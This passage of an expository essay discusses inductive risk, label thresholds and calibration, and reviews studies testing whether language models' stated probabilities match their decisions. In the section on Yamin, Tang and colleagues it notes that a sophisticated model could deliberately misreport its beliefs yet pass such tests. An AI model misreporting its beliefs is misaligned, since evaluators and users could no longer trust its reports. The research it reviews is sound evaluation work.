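Rudner's argument applies well to machine-learning systems that output labels, because they have the built-in cut-off that Harrell objected to. Jeffrey's reply describes a system that outputs probabilities, and growers with different thresholds can use the same probabilities.

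Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief doesn't require accepting a further hypothesis about it. That may be right for a person, but a hospital that installs a model must accept that the model's probabilities are good enough to use. How much testing it should require depends on how badly errors could harm its patients. Rudner's problem therefore remains, but the hospital faces it when it approves the model rather than with every patient.

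Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values influence research before there is any probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to decide how to count the doubtful slides, and counting more of them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous.

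Machine learning has the same problem with its training labels. Suppose specialists look at 100 X-rays and put the chance of pneumonia at 90% for 10 of them, 30% for 20, and zero for the rest. Counting an X-ray as pneumonia when the specialists' figure is above 50% gives 10 cases, while a 20% cut-off gives 30. A model trained on either set of labels could be perfectly calibrated, but its average prediction would be 10% with the first set and 30% with the second. A calibration check compares predictions with the labels, so it can't detect the threshold used to make them. The reference standard in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used a 50% cut-off.

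Training the model on the specialists' probabilities would remove this cut-off and give an average prediction of 15%. Developers would still make other choices, such as whose X-rays to include and what to count as pneumonia. The choice of target also reflects values, as when a hospital uses cost as a measure of illness. Douglas seems right that no probability is free of such choices. But Jeffrey's proposal keeps each user's payoffs out of the prediction, and developers can record their choices so that others can question them.

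### When the output is only an action

If a system outputs only an action or a piece of advice, several of the measurements described earlier stop working:

| Measurement | What remains if there is no stated probability |
|---|---|
| Calibration and Brier score | Nothing, because there is no probability to compare with the outcome |
| ROC curve | One point, because nobody can vary the cut-off |
| Net benefit | A score for the actions taken, but not for those that a different threshold would have led to |
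| Regret | The total, if the payoffs are known and there is a good forecast to compare with, but not the shares due to the forecast and the decision |
| Rambachan's misranking test | The whole test, because it uses only choices and outcomes |

Like the grower's neighbour, someone who sees only the advice can't tell whether the forecast or the payoffs were at fault. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An AI agent that doesn't ask a patient enough questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient. Its developer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

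Language models are easier to study than judges and doctors in one respect: a researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times, changing only the payoffs, without it remembering earlier runs. But a model that recommends protection against frost in 70 of 100 runs might put the chance of frost at 25% every time and apply a 20% threshold inconsistently, so the 70% isn't necessarily its estimate of the chance of frost.

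### Asking for a probability and scoring it

The simplest way to recover a model's prediction is to ask the model for it. *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested language models on questions about people in US census data, such as whether a person's income was above a certain level. The models' probabilities contained a lot of information about the outcomes but were poorly calibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be overconfident when the probabilities were taken from their multiple-choice answers.

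A test on old data can overstate a model's ability, because the answers may be in its training text. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly gives models new questions and scores their probabilities once the answers are known. In its first results, expert human forecasters beat the best model. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Lower scores are better. The institute projected then that models would catch up in late 2026. Models have improved since, so those scores are a poor guide to how the newest ones would do.

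Forecasting tournaments come close to measuring prediction alone. The forecasters don't act on their answers, and the organisers learn the outcome regardless of what anyone predicted, so selective labels aren't a problem. But a good score doesn't show that a model would use the same probability when making a decision.

### Do the actions match the stated probabilities?

Researchers often call a model's stated probability its "belief". Yamin, Tang and colleagues test whether this belief could explain the model's actions, without assuming anything about how the model weighs different mistakes. The belief has to pass two tests. First, once we know the belief, also knowing the action should not help us predict the outcome. Second, as the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the disease is present.

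Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations about the same patients, it diagnoses the disease in 40. Of those 40, 20 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. The stated probabilities are calibrated, but the disease is three times as common among the patients the model diagnosed as among the rest. The diagnoses reflect information that the stated probabilities leave out. A judge's decisions can also reflect information that researchers lack, but here the researchers have seen everything the model saw.

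The experiments covered four versions of this problem: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, high and minimal. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's action contained information about the outcome that its stated probability didn't. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the difference.

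Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the other models. Actions shifted clearly in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one, Llama on fever.

These tests rely on an exclusion restriction like the one in Rambachan's study of judges. They assume that the model's payoffs depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. A model that was more cautious with older patients could fail the first test even if it reported its beliefs accurately. Passing both tests also doesn't prove that the model uses the probability it states, because, as the researchers note, a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

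### Inferring beliefs and payoffs from choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) drew on many answers from a model instead of treating any single one as its belief. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three settings: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision under various payoffs. They then inferred a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

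For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that the probability of choosing to act follows

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})}=a+b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad b>0.$$

The model's threshold is the value of $z$ whose log odds equal $-a/b$, where it is equally likely to act or not. Its choices change sharply there if $b$ is large and are noisy if $b$ is small.

For the most capable models, ranking cases by the inferred number put pairs in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time when predicting held-back answers. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their stated probabilities summarised their behaviour less well. So asking a strong model for a probability is a fairly good way to find out what its decisions depend on, at least for one-off decisions like these.

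The inferred thresholds show whether models follow their instructions. A prompt can instruct a model to act above a probability of 33%, state that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins 2 or loses 1. All three imply the same threshold for someone who maximises the average payoff. When the prompt described a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, came closest to the instructed thresholds.

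The probability a model gives also depends on when the researcher asks for it. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the passages. A probability from a separate conversation may therefore differ from the one that led to a particular action. Asking in the same conversation avoids this, but the question may change what the model does next.

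If we have only choices, separating beliefs from payoffs is much harder. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely choices fit the theory that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. If option $i$ has expected utility $\eta_i$, the chance of choosing it is

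$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{\alpha\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}}.$$

Choices are random when the sensitivity $\alpha$ is 0, and the best option is chosen more often as $\alpha$ grows. With two options worth 0.6 and 0.5, the better one is chosen 50% of the time at $\alpha=0$ and 88% at $\alpha=20$.

In simulations, Helzner could estimate $\alpha$ well but could learn little from the same choices about beliefs and utilities separately. A higher probability with a lower utility can produce nearly the same expected utility as a lower probability with a higher utility, so the resulting choices look alike. Adding choices with known probabilities should solve this problem given enough data, because it leaves only the utilities unknown. But at realistic sample sizes, adding them narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%.

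Helzner then tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several gambles to take, with 300 choices at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as temperature rose in both tasks. Claude's showed no clear trend, but the insurance test would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's, so Helzner treats that result as inconclusive. The estimates also depend on the options in each task, so they can't show which model is more rational in general. A model with very inaccurate beliefs could still get a high score, because the method doesn't compare beliefs with outcomes.

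### Training a model to keep the steps apart

When the prompt states the payoffs, only one action is right for a given belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* to test six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. They first gave the model only the evidence, asked for a probability five times, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with payoffs and asked for a probability and an action.

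In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support has a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out has a loss of 1,000, so support is the better choice when the chance of dropping out is above $100/1100$, or about 9%. If a model gives a 60% chance of dropping out but decides against support, its decision is inconsistent with its prediction.

When the researchers asked for an answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Changing the payoffs also shifted the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence was the same. This is like a forecaster letting the cost of protection affect the forecast of frost. Asking for written reasoning helped the larger models, and for three of them, decisions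 contradicted the probabilities only 5% to 8% of the time.

The researchers next trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that followed from it. This reduced both kinds of error, even in fields absent from the training examples. The models did worse when payoffs were described in unfamiliar ways, and those trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of such cases.

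In another test, the researchers omitted one or both costs and added an irrelevant detail, such as how long the support would take to arrange. No action can be justified unless both costs are known, so the right response is to give a probability, name what is missing and decline to decide. Before training, models asked for a direct answer correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, all but the smallest Gemma model did so at least 93% of the time, but they were worse at choosing an action than models trained only to decide.

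The researchers therefore split the work between two trained versions of each model. One checked whether the costs were complete and passed complete cases to the other for a decision. For five of the six models, the pair gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases, better than a single trained model did. However, a response counted as right if it fit the model's own stated probability, so a model that put the struggling student's chance of dropping out at 2% and withheld support would count as correct even if that estimate was wrong.
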